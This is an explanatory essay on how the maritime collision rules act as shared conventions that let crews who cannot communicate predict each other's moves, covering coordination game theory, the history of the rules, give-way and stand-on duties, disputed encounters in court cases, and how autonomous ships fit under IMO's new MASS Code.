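# How shared conventions make autonomous agents' intentions predictable, from ships' collision rules to AI agents

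## Why strangers need a shared rule to avoid each other

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972, which seafarers call the COLREGs or the collision rules, are the traffic rules of the sea. According to *COLREG*, a summary by the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations agency for shipping), the 41 rules, in six parts, apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. They cover which ship keeps out of the other's way, which lights a ship shows at night and what its whistle signals mean. They have to work for crews who have never met and may share no language. Engineers are now writing the same rules into software for ships that steer themselves, and AI agents built by different developers face a similar problem when they first have to act together.

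The problem itself fits in a table with four cells. Two ships, A and B, approach each other bow to bow on open water, and the crews cannot talk. Each crew can turn to starboard (right) or to port (left). If both turn to starboard, the ships pass port side to port side and nobody is hurt. If both turn to port, they pass starboard side to starboard side, which is just as good. But if one turns to starboard and the other to port, both ships swing towards the same stretch of water and collide. Score a clear passage as 1 and a collision as 0, with A's score first:

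| | B turns to starboard | B turns to port |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns to starboard** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A turns to port** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Always turn to starboard" is a safe rule if both crews follow it, and so is "always turn to port". If the crews have no rule and each tosses a fair coin, they turn in different directions half the time and collide.

Even when most crews tend to turn the same way, many meetings still end in collision. If each crew independently turns to starboard with probability *p*, two crews collide with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.9, that is 18 collisions in every hundred such meetings. If every crew instead chooses by tossing a fair coin, a crew that settles on one side will still collide half the time, so no crew can improve its odds alone.

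The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called situations of this kind coordination problems. Each agent has to choose an action, the outcome depends on everyone's choices, and the agents' interests largely coincide. The problem is that there is more than one good way to match up. Each matching cell in the table is an equilibrium, meaning that neither crew could have done better by changing only its own action. One of Lewis's examples is a winding two-lane road, where it matters little to anyone which side drivers keep to, as long as they all keep to the same side.

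Even competent and considerate crews might not sort this out for themselves. Good will is already part of the table, since neither crew gains anything from the other's loss.

 

(Correction: that last sentence should read "Such confidence would be misplaced, because the table already assumes good will: neither crew gains anything from the other's loss.")

Skill helps a captain turn well but doesn't determine which way to turn, and neither does clever reasoning. Captain A should turn to starboard if captain B will, and B will if B expects A to, and so on, but the same reasoning works equally well for turning to port.

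Something outside the table has to break the tie. The economist Thomas Schelling, on whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) Lewis drew, proposed the focal point, an option that stands out to both parties, so that each expects the other to pick it even though the payoffs do not favour it. But what stands out depends on past experience. Kemp (2007) recounts in *The Colregs and the Princess Alice* that in the early days of steam, ships kept to the port side in the Mersey and to the starboard side in the Thames. If a Liverpool master and a London master approached each other on a third river, each would find their home custom the obvious choice, and both would steer for the same bank.

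A convention is more reliable. It is a way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to, even though another way would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out that everyone eats and sleeps, but these are not conventions, whereas driving on the right in the United States is one. A convention doesn't need an agreement behind it. David Hume gave the example of two men in a boat who come to row in time without promising each other anything.

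Lewis also required a convention to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the practice, knows that the others know it, and so on. Some game theorists think this is too strict, because it would make it very hard for a new convention to start in a large society. The dispute matters less at sea, because watch officers have to learn the rules in a published treaty, which makes those rules about as close to common knowledge as strangers can have.

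A convention can also have people do different things. In another of Lewis's examples, a telephone call cuts out, and the two people are reconnected only if one calls back and the other waits. Both can follow a single rule, "call back if and only if you made the original call". Ships meeting head-on also follow one rule but move in different directions: when both turn to starboard, the eastbound ship heads south and the westbound ship heads north. The telephone rule works only if both people can tell who made the call. Crews on crossing courses must likewise be able to tell their roles apart, because the collision rules give them different duties.

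### Predictable is not the same as legible

A convention makes behaviour predictable, but crews also need it to be legible. Predictability is how closely an agent's behaviour matches what an observer who knows its goal or duty expects. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the agent's behaviour or signals.

A ship's movements can be predictable to its own supervisor but not to the crews of nearby ships. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (2019), Porathe imagines software that tracks traffic over a very long range and foresees a tight situation hours before a human navigator would. Suppose it turns the ship ten degrees now to avoid a cluster of vessels three hours away. A supervisor ashore who can see the plan expects the turn, but an officer on a ship two miles away sees no reason for it and cannot tell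 whether the other ship is making room, heading for a different port or malfunctioning. Porathe concludes that autonomous ships must be both predictable and transparent to the people around them.

### How passing port to port became the rule

Sailing crews had their own customs long before steamships. An early report on steamer accidents, reproduced in Irish Waterways History's *The rules of the road* (2019), describes a rule that courts recognised for sailing vessels meeting on opposite tacks. It also describes the lack of defined rules for steamers as a problem. A Commons select committee had suggested some in 1831, but nobody had adopted them.

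In 1840 Trinity House, the London maritime corporation, issued two rules for steamers. A steamer passing another vessel in a narrow channel had to keep that vessel on its own port side. Steamers on different courses that risked collision had to turn to starboard and pass port to port. The government was slow to legislate, and in February 1841 a minister told the Commons that influential advisers opposed it, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament combined the two rules into one in the Steam Navigation Act 1846.

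The open-water rule still led to collisions. Seamen called it the "larboard helm rule" because pushing the tiller to larboard (port) turns a ship to starboard. It worked when both crews saw a collision coming. When one crew saw danger and the other expected to pass clear, Kemp writes, it proved lethal, because a safe passage could become a collision if only one ship turned. New rules in 1863 therefore required both ships to turn only when two steamships met end-on or nearly so. By 1869 almost all maritime nations had accepted the rules, according to a speaker in Hansard. The speaker blamed two of the articles for collisions but still thought it undesirable to meddle with the rules without sufficient cause. That caution makes sense, because a flawed rule that all ships share may be safer than a better one that only half of them know.

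The 1863 rules had also dropped the requirement to keep to starboard in narrow channels, which had been working well. On 3 September 1878 the paddle steamer *Princess Alice*, with about 700 passengers, was coming up the Thames as the collier *Bywell Castle* came down. The masters probably saw each other's lights when they were about a mile apart, some four minutes before impact. Captain Harrison of the *Bywell Castle* turned to starboard, as the old channel rule would have required. Captain Grinsted turned the *Princess Alice* to port, probably to stay on the inside of the bend, where the tide against him was weaker. Around 600 people died in the collision.

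Grinsted was among the dead, so Kemp's account of his reasoning is speculative, as Kemp says himself. On that account, each man had a sensible reason for his turn, but the two turns together put them in a losing cell of the table. The comparison still holds even though Grinsted wanted the slacker water, because Lewis allowed for agents who prefer different equilibria, so long as they care much more about matching than about which match they get.

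The channel rule came back in 1880, and Kemp judges that it has worked well since. The 1972 regulations, which replaced a 1960 set and came into force in 1977, still require two power-driven ships meeting head-on to both turn to starboard. Kemp thinks any rule that needs action from both ships is dangerous, and would prefer fewer head-on meetings. Traffic separation schemes can reduce these meetings by setting up one-way lanes at sea. The Dover Strait got the first scheme in 1967. IMO cites a 1981 study that found 60 collisions there between 1956 and 1960 and 16 twenty years later, while collisions rose sharply in areas without schemes. Other changes in shipping over those decades may explain part of the drop, but the contrast with other areas suggests that the lanes helped.

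### Where autonomous ships stand in law

An autonomous ship is one that software steers for some or all of a voyage, with or without people supervising. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) uses a wider legal category, which covers any cargo ship within its scope that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction", including ships that people operate remotely from shore. More automation on the bridge does not by itself bring a ship into this category.

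The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory instrument, as IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) had announced. It says an autonomous ship "should comply" with the existing collision rules, rather than creating a separate set for autonomous ships. The ship's navigation system should have a means of acting in accordance with those rules, and the ship has no privilege over conventional ships. The Code says "should" because it is voluntary, but the collision rules are not optional, since they already apply to all vessels.

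Porathe considered writing new rules for autonomous ships, or having the machines negotiate each encounter among themselves, but argued that as long as these ships meet human crews, everyone needs a few common rules that are easy to understand. The coordination game supports this, because a second convention known only to the machines would recreate the problem of conflicting rules on the Mersey and the Thames.

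The Code also requires a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds this requirement hard to reconcile with defining autonomy as control without human intervention, and questions whether a completely autonomous function could exist in practice. The adopted text keeps both the requirement and the definition. Control of the ship may therefore pass from software to a person in the middle of an encounter with another crew.

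The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, when it is due to work on a framework for gathering experience with the voluntary Code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead.

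## How the rules decide who gives way and who holds course

When two ships are on crossing courses, one has to give way and the other has to hold its course. The crews have made no arrangement, so each has to work out both roles from what it can see. Under the collision rules, a crew first establishes whether the ships risk colliding, then identifies the kind of encounter, which determines each ship's duty.

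Two cargo ships are in open water on a clear night. Ship A is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Ship B is 6 nautical miles to the north-east of Ship A, heading west at the same speed. Both are under engine power, and neither crew uses the radio.

### Whether the ships risk colliding

The basic test needs only a compass. An officer on A takes B's bearing, the direction in which B appears, measured in degrees clockwise from north. A few minutes later the officer takes it again. Under Rule 7, risk of collision exists "if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably ...". If both crews keep their course and speed, they will record this:

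| Minutes elapsed | Bearing of B from A | Bearing of A from B | Distance apart (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 045° | 225° | 6.0 |
| 6 | 045° | 225° | 4.3 |
| 12 | 045° | 225° | 2.6 |
| 18 | 045° | 225° | 0.9 |

The two ships' bearings from each other always differ by exactly 180°, so if one is steady, the other must be too. Two UK Supreme Court justices, Briggs and Hamblen (2021), explained this in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, a ruling on a collision off the port of Jebel Ali. The warning is therefore available to both crews at once, and each can expect the other to have it, though neither can be sure. The two ships in that case closed on a steady bearing for 23 minutes on a clear night and still collided.

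Radar plotters and navigation software get to the same answer by calculation. Let **p** be B's position relative to A, and **v** B's velocity relative to A. After a time *t* the gap between the ships is **p** + **v***t*, and the square of its length is **p**·**p** + 2*t*(**p**·**v**) + *t*²(**v**·**v**). Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the closest point of approach, and putting that time back into the gap gives the distance:

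*t* = −(**p**·**v**) / (**v**·**v**)

*d* = |**p** + **v***t*|

A negative *t* means the ships have already passed their closest point. If their velocities are identical, **v** is zero, so the distance between them never changes and the first formula is undefined.

For A and B, the first coordinate is miles east and the second is miles north. B starts at **p** = (4.24, 4.24). B's velocity is (−12, 0) and A's is (0, 12), so **v** = (−12, −12). Then **p**·**v** is about −101.8 and **v**·**v** is 288, which makes *t* about 0.354 hours, or 21 minutes. At that moment *d* is zero, so the ships collide.

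If B's speed is reduced to 10 knots and nothing else changes, A passes ahead of B after 23 minutes, with 0.54 miles between them. But the bearing changes only from 045° to 047° in the first six minutes, and reaches 051° after twelve. An officer who took two bearings early on could easily call that steady, and an officer who called it a safe pass would be relying on half a mile. The rules give no number for either judgement. The U.S. Coast Guard confirms, in its answers to common questions, that they define no distinct passing distance. Their default on risk of collision, as worded in IMO's 2026 edition, is "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist."

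Under Rule 7, a risk of collision may remain even when the bearing plainly changes, particularly near a very large vessel or a tow, or at close range. The formulas treat ships as points and ignore their size. A tug whose bearing is changing may pass safely clear while the barge on the line behind it does not.

Briggs and Hamblen argue that a compass should still come before radar because a rule for everybody has to work for every vessel, down to a dinghy with an outboard motor, and because equipment fails or gets pointed at the wrong thing. In the Jebel Ali collision, the tanker *Alexandra 1* had a broken AIS set (the radio system that broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed), and the container ship *Ever Smart* had its radar plotter trained on a pilot launch until the moment of impact. Either crew could have taken a compass bearing. Rule 7 still requires crews with radar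 to use it properly, and forbids them to assume anything from scanty information, "especially scanty radar information".

### Which kind of encounter it is

When ships are at risk of colliding and their crews can see each other, three rules determine what each ship must do. Ships that cannot see each other in fog come under Rule 19, which designates no stand-on vessel. The rules below are condensed from the U.S. Coast Guard's *Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*. A ship's beam is the direction at right angles to its length.

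| Encounter | Test | What a crew sees at night | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One ship comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the beam | From the ship behind: the other's white sternlight, neither sidelight | The overtaking ship keeps out of the way |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | Two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses | The other's masthead lights in line or nearly so, and/or both sidelights | Both turn to starboard |
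| Crossing (Rule 15) | Two power-driven ships cross in any other way | Usually one sidelight, red or green | The ship with the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way |

Rule 13, which covers overtaking, applies first because it overrides the other two. Briggs and Hamblen say the three rules together cover "the whole of the ground" for ships closing on a steady bearing.

The arcs of a ship's lights match the tests in the rules. A green sidelight shows from right ahead to 22.5° behind the starboard beam, an arc of 112.5°, and a red one covers the same arc to port. The white sternlight covers the remaining 135°. An observer can therefore tell from the colour alone which sector of the other ship they are in. Only the head-on test lacks exact limits. In *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited*, the English judge Foxton (2026) refused to read a fixed angle into the words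 "nearly ahead".

In the example, B lies 45° to the right of A's bow, and A lies 45° to the left of B's. They are crossing, because neither is close to dead ahead of the other or in the other's stern sector, which begins 112.5° from the bow. A must give way because it has B to starboard, and B must stand on. A's officer sees a red light to starboard, which the Coast Guard describes as the sign that one's own vessel is the give-way vessel. B's officer sees a green light to port.

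The roles would also match on other crossing courses. If the bearing is steady, the line joining the two ships gets shorter but does not turn, so both ships must be moving sideways off it in the same direction and at the same rate (here, north-west at about 8.5 knots). To somebody on A facing B, north-west is to the left, so A's bow points to the left of B and B is to starboard. Somebody on B facing A has north-west on the right, so A is to port. As long as each ship moves more or less the way it points, two ships on a steady bearing cannot both have the other to starboard, or both to port. Each officer can therefore apply the rule to their own view, and their roles will match without any communication. If the sideways speed is zero, both ships are travelling along the line, either meeting head-on or one behind the other.

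The starboard-side test works only if either ship can get out of the way. Often one can't, so Rule 18 ranks vessels by how freely they can manoeuvre. At the top are vessels "not under command", which exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre, and vessels whose work restricts their movement, such as dredgers and cable-layers. Next come vessels fishing with gear that hampers their movement, then sailing vessels, then ordinary power-driven ships. Each must keep out of the way of those above it, though a fishing vessel need do so only "so far as possible". A ship that can barely leave its track because of its draught (its depth in the water) has weaker protection, in that most other vessels must avoid impeding its safe passage if they can. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proceedings of the Marine Safety Council* (1973) noted that the 1972 revision had gathered these priorities into one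 rule for ease of reference.

If A had trawl nets out, the duties in the example would swap, and B would have to give way to a ship on its port side. B's crew can know this only from the special lights or shapes that a fishing vessel shows. Similarly, the Coast Guard says that others assume a ship is not restricted by its work unless it displays the right signals. The overtaking rule overrides the ranking, so a yacht overtaking a tanker must keep clear of it.

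### When a crew is unsure

At night, an officer who can see only a few lights sometimes cannot tell which rule applies, so the rules set defaults for cases of doubt. An officer in any doubt about whether a situation is head-on must assume that it is (Rule 14(c)), and one in any doubt about whether their own ship is overtaking must assume that it is (Rule 13(c)). Rule 12 has a similar provision for a sailing crew that cannot tell which side another boat has the wind on.

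All of these give a doubtful crew a duty to move, never the duty to hold course. That guards against the worst misunderstanding, in which two crews carry on towards each other, each expecting the other to turn. The drawback is that both may sometimes move when only one needed to.

The head-on default usually prevents harm when two crews read the same encounter differently. Suppose an officer sees another ship just to the left of the bow and cannot tell whether the ships are crossing or meeting head-on. The officer should hold course in a crossing but turn to starboard in a head-on meeting. As Healy and Sweeney (1992) explain in *The Starboard Hand Rule Under the 1972 Collision Regulations*, Rule 14(c) requires the officer to assume the meeting is head-on and turn. If the other crew reads the encounter as a crossing, they have to give way and will normally turn to starboard too, which carries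 the ships apart.

When a crew coming up behind another ship is unsure whether it is overtaking or crossing, it must assume it is overtaking and keep clear. If it is approaching on the other ship's port side, the doubt makes no difference, because it would have to keep clear in either case. If it is approaching on the starboard side, a crossing would instead oblige the ship in front to give way. The unsure crew behind must still keep clear, but the crew in front may see a crossing and move too. The default therefore ensures that at least one ship acts, but not that only one does.

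Under Rule 13(d), an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is finally past, and no later change of bearing turns it into a crossing ship. Bearings change as one ship passes another, and a ship that overtakes to starboard soon draws far enough forward to see the other's green sidelight. If the crew reclassified the encounter at that point, it would count as a crossing with the other ship to port, and their ship would become the stand-on vessel halfway through its own manoeuvre. Healy and Sweeney add that the bar on reclassifying applies only where there was a risk of collision to begin with.

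### What the give-way vessel has to do

Rule 16 requires A to take early and substantial action to keep well clear, so far as possible. Rule 15 adds that A should avoid crossing ahead of B if circumstances allow. Otherwise A's crew may choose how to keep clear, and Rule 8 mentions turning, slowing down, stopping and reversing. Briggs and Hamblen call the obligation almost unqualified, since it excuses A only from actions that are impossible or would cause immediate danger.

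The formulas show how much an early turn increases the passing distance. If A turns 45° to starboard six minutes after the first sighting, when the ships are 4.3 miles apart, it points straight at B, but B keeps moving west and A passes about 1.6 miles astern of it. If A makes the same turn at eighteen minutes, the distance is about 0.35 miles. The actual distance would be even smaller, because this calculation assumes that A turns instantly, and a loaded cargo ship takes time to turn.

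### Why holding course is a duty

Seafarers used to call the stand-on vessel "privileged" and the give-way vessel "burdened", and the old words still influence how people think about the rules. Healy and Sweeney call "privileged" a misnomer because both ships have an obligation. When people ask about right of way, the Coast Guard answers that the rules "do not grant privileges or rights, they impose responsibilities".

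The reason becomes clear if B's crew tries to help. Go back to the six-minute mark, treat every turn as instantaneous, and work out the closest distance in nautical miles for each pair of choices:

| | B holds course | B turns 45° to port | B turns 45° to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds course** | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **A turns 45° to starboard** | 1.6 | 0 | 3.0 |

B's turn to port and A's turn to starboard would each avoid a collision if the other ship held its course, but together they point the ships straight at each other, and the collision comes sooner than if neither had turned. A's crew can plan a safe turn only if it knows where B will be, and it can predict this because B has a duty to hold course. Briggs and Hamblen quote a judge in a 1908 case who said that the stand-on vessel keeps its course and speed "so as to enable the giving-way vessel to keep out of her way".

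The duty to keep course and speed exists to make the stand-on vessel predictable, so it allows changes of heading and speed that belong to the manoeuvre the ship is engaged in. Courts have held that a ship keeps its course while it follows a bend in a river, and keeps its speed while it slows to pick up a pilot. In a 1928 case, an old sailing ketch struggling across the Bristol Channel in a strong cross-current made large changes of heading to avoid being swept past its destination, and the court found that it had kept its course and speed. Briggs and Hamblen add the condition that the object of the manoeuvre must be reasonably apparent to the give-way vessel. In the terms used earlier, the stand-on vessel's plan must be legible to the other ship, not just predictable to those who already know it.

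### Must hold, may act, must act

All this depends on A's crew giving way. Rule 17 covers what B's crew does if A's crew doesn't, and a guide by Cockcroft and Lameijer, which Healy and Sweeney quote, divides the encounter into stages.

At long range, before there is a risk of collision, both crews are free to do as they like. Once there is a risk, A must give way and B must hold its course. Cockcroft and Lameijer suggest that the risk might begin at 5 to 8 miles for two power-driven ships crossing in the open sea.

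In the next stage, B's crew *may* act. Rule 17(a)(ii) permits them to avoid the collision by B's manoeuvre alone, as soon as it becomes apparent that A is not taking appropriate action. They must sound the whistle signal for doubt before or during the manoeuvre. The suggested outer limit for this stage is 2 to 3 miles. In the example, B would reach that range between 11 and 14 minutes after the first sighting, with 7 to 11 minutes left before the collision. The crew must judge when A's failure to act is "apparent", and the rule gives no figure that a programmer could copy into software.

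Finally, B *must* act once the ships are so close that A can no longer prevent a collision alone. Rule 17(b) then requires B to do whatever will best help to avoid the collision. Under Rule 17(d), A still has a duty to give way throughout these stages.

So in the middle stage both crews may lawfully manoeuvre, and may do so in the same minute. Under Rule 17(c), therefore, a power-driven ship that acts early in a crossing must not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on its own port side. In the table above, if A's crew belatedly makes the expected turn to starboard, a port turn by B causes a collision, whereas a starboard turn widens the gap to 3 miles. In the case that later came before Foxton, the trial judge blamed the collision chiefly on one ship's last-minute swing to port, which would have been wrong whether the ships were meeting head-on or crossing. The limit does not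 apply in the final stage. Healy and Sweeney presume that this is because, at very close quarters, an unorthodox turn may be the only one left.

The 1972 revision first allowed the stand-on vessel to act before it was required to. An older text in The Gazette, Britain's official public record, has that vessel keep its course and speed, with a note that it must also act once the other ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. It could not act any earlier. A 1965 critique from the U.S. Naval Institute called this "a rather dubious privilege" because, read literally, the rule required a crew to steam knowingly into danger.

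The article describes how a captain named Nibbs saw the lights of a small freighter about three miles off on the port bow. A radar plot showed that the ships would collide. Nibbs held course, as the rule required, until they were about half a mile apart. A second ship to starboard left room for only a slight turn that way. Nibbs sounded five blasts on the whistle and got no reply, so he slowed sharply and put the rudder hard to port. The freighter crossed ahead with 150 yards to spare, without ever altering its course or speed.

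Healy and Sweeney point out that a crew in that position could be at fault for failing to hold course if it moved before the critical point, or for failing to act if it moved after. The critical point depended on how quickly the other ship could turn or stop, which a crew unfamiliar with that ship could hardly judge by day, let alone at night from a pair of lights. Under American law at the time, a stand-on vessel that moved too early or too late could owe half of the total damages, however badly the other ship had behaved.

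The *Pomaron* is the standard example of a stand-on vessel changing course too soon. Its officer watched the *Alleghany* for an hour in clear daylight. The *Alleghany* was the give-way vessel, but it had no lookout and nobody aboard had noticed the *Pomaron*. When the ships were about a mile apart, the *Pomaron*'s officer could see no one on the *Alleghany*'s bridge and turned slightly to starboard. The *Alleghany*'s crew then noticed the *Pomaron* and turned to port at full speed. The *Pomaron* turned to port and reversed, but struck the *Alleghany*, which sank. The court reluctantly held the *Pomaron* partly at fault for changing course.

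The early turn may have done little to cause this. The court found only that nobody had shown it did *not* contribute, and a ship without a lookout was likely to hit something eventually. The Naval Institute's article draws the opposite lesson, that the *Pomaron* should have turned much earlier, before its duty to hold course began. Still, the sequence shows the mechanism. The stand-on vessel changed course just as the other crew woke up and improvised, and both ships' first turns took them towards the same water.

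Collisions caused by waiting too long are easier to find. In the cases Healy and Sweeney collect from after the revision took effect, courts repeatedly blamed stand-on vessels for holding course too long. The *Stena Freighter* bore 40 per cent of the blame for a collision that sank the *Seiryu*. Its watch officer had decided from a radar plot that the *Seiryu* would pass astern, turned to chart work, and let the only other person on the bridge go below. The *Cinderella* bore 30 per cent and the *Tosca* 35. The fishing vessel *Shaun* bore half, because a tug had held a steady course towards it the whole time they were in sight.

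Healy and Sweeney conclude that courts will find fault with a crew that stubbornly holds course after the other vessel's failure to give way should have been apparent. Rule 17(a)(ii) says only that the crew "may" act, but in practice the permission is close to an obligation. The cases of the *Stena Freighter* and the *Cinderella* are weaker evidence about timing than they first appear, because nobody was looking and so neither crew weighed up when to act. An appeal court warned in 1958 that navigation would become "a game of bluff" if a crew had to speculate that the other ship would disobey, which explains why the rule could not simply let the stand-on vessel move whenever its crew felt nervous.

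### When a crew may depart from the rules

Under Rule 2, which applies to everything above, obeying the rules does not excuse a crew that neglects an ordinary seamanlike precaution. Rule 2 also allows for special circumstances, such as a ship's own limitations, in which a crew may have to depart from the rules "to avoid immediate danger".

In the Supreme Court, the *Alexandra 1*'s side argued that good seamanship could displace the crossing rules altogether. Briggs and Hamblen called this approach misconceived. They held that compliance is itself the first principle of good seamanship, and that Rule 2 justifies only a limited departure that passes a "stern test of necessity". An earlier authority they cite requires clear proof that keeping to the rules would have caused the danger. This strictness protects the other crew, which cannot predict when a ship will make its own exception to the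 rules.

When ships come out of a fog bank already too close for the rules on ships in sight of each other to work, Healy and Sweeney treat the case as one of special circumstances under Rule 2. The *Pomaron*'s argument under an older version of this exception failed because the court did not think the ships were in immediate danger when they were still a mile apart, about five minutes before the collision. Under the present Rule 17, the *Pomaron*'s officer would probably not need the exception, since an empty bridge on a ship that has held its course for an hour is good evidence that the ship will not give way.

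## Encounters that two crews can read differently

The duties in the collision rules match only if both crews put the encounter in the same category. If one crew sees an overtaking and the other a crossing, each may hold its course and wait for the other to move, believing that it is following the rules. A crew in doubt has to assume that it must act, but this default doesn't help when a crew is confident about the wrong category.

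### Overtaking or crossing

Suppose ship A heads north at 14 knots. Ship B is two miles away on A's starboard side, exactly 22.5° behind A's beam, and steers 356° at 14.4 knots. The courses are almost parallel, so the ships close at only about one knot. The bearing stays steady, and they collide in two hours.

A's crew thinks B is slightly further back than it is, so they see B as an overtaking ship that must keep clear. B's crew thinks B is slightly further forward than it is, so they see a crossing in which A must give way because B is on its starboard side. Salter (2018), a master mariner, uses a very similar pair of ships in *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* to show how each crew can expect the other to yield. He was explaining the rules to a team writing collision-avoidance software.

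At night, B's crew may not be able to tell whether they are overtaking or crossing, because A's white sternlight does not cut off sharply where its green sidelight begins. The technical annex that Foxton quotes allows each light to fade out over as much as 5° beyond its limit, so B's crew may see both lights at once across a band of up to 10°. Waves that push A's bow a few degrees either way can also change which lights they see.

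Salter compares this with the collision of the tankers *Pacific Glory* and *Allegro* in the English Channel on 23 October 1970. In Salter's account, which relies on a book by R. A. Cahill, the ships kept approaching each other until a minute before the collision, when the crews tried to turn away and their sterns hit. Cedre reports that the accident killed 13 of the *Pacific Glory*'s 42 crew members.

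If each crew believed it was standing on, both may have waited for the last stage of Rule 17, which would explain the late turns. But the geometry is more certain than what happened. BFI's *The Pacific Glory Supertanker Aftermath*, a catalogue entry for a television report from the scene, describes the *Allegro* veering to avoid another vessel before it struck. That doesn't fit easily with two crews holding course, so the case is safer as an illustration than as proof that a misread category caused the deaths.

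Crews can also misjudge a heading by much more than a few degrees. Professional Mariner reports that, after the *Seagate* and the *Timor Stream* collided, investigators found that the *Seagate*'s chief officer had misjudged the other ship's heading by about 50° and mistaken a crossing for an overtaking. The chief officer never took a visual bearing, and the *Timor Stream*'s master, alone on watch, noticed the *Seagate* only moments before impact. The type of encounter can be disputed even in good visibility, as in *The Auriga* (1977), a case in Lloyd's Law Reports. Two southbound ships had collided after dark, and the judge had to decide whether they had been crossing or overtaking.

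### Head-on or crossing

The bulk carriers *Kiveli* and *Afina I* collided off southern Greece before dawn on 13 March 2021. Twenty-two minutes earlier, they were 8.7 miles apart on courses 7° from exactly opposite. The *Afina I* lay 2.1° to the left of the *Kiveli*'s bow, and the *Kiveli* lay 4.9° to the right of the *Afina I*'s. According to the trial judgment, *Monford Management Limited v Afina Navigation Limited* (Bryan, 2025), the *Afina I*'s owners argued that the ships were meeting head-on, so both had to turn to starboard. The *Kiveli*'s owners argued that the ships were crossing, so the *Afina I* had to give way and the *Kiveli* had to hold course.

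Whether the head-on rule applies depends partly on how far off the bow another ship can be and still count as "nearly ahead". The *Kiveli*'s owners proposed 3°, the furthest angle at which both of a ship's sidelights should be visible. Only the *Kiveli* had the other ship within that limit, so the test would have put the two crews in different positions. The nautical assessor, an experienced seafarer who advised the trial judge, used 5°. The textbook *Farwell's Rules of the Nautical Road* favours 5° to 6°, but notes that several American courts have allowed up to 11.25°. Before the appeal, Thornton (2025), a master mariner and lawyer, argued in *A critique of The Kiveli judgment* that the drafting history supported a narrow head-on rule.

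Foxton, who rejected any fixed angle on appeal, also held that a crew need not see both of the other ship's sidelights for the head-on rule to apply. It is enough that the other ship's two masthead lights are in line or nearly so. The rule then applies until the risk of collision has passed. Quadrant Chambers' *Head on or crossing situation* (2026), by the *Afina I*'s barristers, explains that this spares crews from switching rules while the danger continues.

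Bryan held that the head-on rule applies to a ship if its own crew has the right view, whatever the other crew sees, because a crew can know only its own view. Bryan also held that if one crew is in doubt, both ships must treat the meeting as head-on, although a confident crew cannot tell that the other is in doubt. Both points matter to crews who cannot talk, but they remain open because Foxton could decide the appeal without ruling on either.

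The ambiguity probably did not cause the collision. The *Kiveli*'s chief officer was alone on watch and not keeping a proper lookout, and the bridge microphones recorded singing a few minutes before impact. The ship edged to port twice and then turned hard to port with two minutes left. On either reading of the encounter, that hard turn was wrong and the *Afina I* was right to turn to starboard. Bryan put 80 per cent of the blame on the *Kiveli* and said the share would have been the same if the ships had been crossing.

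### Two rules for the same water

On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving Jebel Ali by a dredged channel slightly less than 0.2 nautical miles wide. The tanker *Alexandra 1* was waiting outside the channel, barely moving, for a pilot who was still aboard the *Ever Smart*. The ships had been in sight of each other on a steady bearing for about 23 minutes when they collided. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021), the *Ever Smart* was moving at 12.4 knots at the moment of collision and the *Alexandra 1* at 2.4 knots.

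The *Alexandra 1* had the other ship to starboard, so under the crossing rules it had to give way. But Rule 9 requires ships following a narrow channel to keep to the channel's starboard side, and the *Alexandra 1* was about to enter one. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both held that the crossing rules did not apply. They thought the channel rule displaced them when one ship was leaving the channel and another was preparing to enter it. They also thought a ship had to be on a reasonably steady course to count as a crossing ship, and the *Alexandra 1* was drifting at one or two knots.

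The Supreme Court reversed them on both points. A ship can wander and still stay on a steady bearing, which is the sign of danger, and other crews may not notice small changes in its course. The court would set the crossing rules aside at the channel only out of compelling necessity. That arises once an incoming ship is "shaping to enter", meaning it is on its final approach and lining up with its own side of the channel. It does not arise while the ship is merely waiting, because the ship can still keep clear.

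The court refused to let good seamanship replace the crossing rules. It reasoned that two crews are inherently safer when they know which of them must keep clear than when each takes some sensible but unspecified action without knowing what the other will do, as in the coordination game.

The argument does not explain this collision well, because neither crew was following a rule that the other had misread. Teare (2022), the original trial judge, who had to divide the liability again, describes what each master believed. The *Alexandra 1*'s master overheard port control talking to a tug, mistook the tug for the *Ever Smart*, and concluded that the *Ever Smart* would turn to port on leaving the channel. This made no sense to the master, but the master did not ask. The *Ever Smart*'s master probably assumed that the ships would pass port to port, and did not keep watching. A clearer rule about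 who gives way would not have corrected either belief.

The second hearing offers some support for the court's argument, because it judged the same ship on the same night under a different rule. In the first trial, applying the standard of good seamanship, Teare had faulted the *Alexandra 1* for failing to turn towards the channel four or five minutes before the collision. Under the specific duty in the crossing rules, he found that it should have acted about eight minutes sooner and made a different manoeuvre, a large turn to starboard no later than about 13 minutes before the collision. The nautical assessors at the first trial thought it reasonable for the tanker to approach the first buoys, keeping to its own side. At the second, different assessors, whom Teare asked specifically about the crossing rules, thought it should stay away from the entrance.

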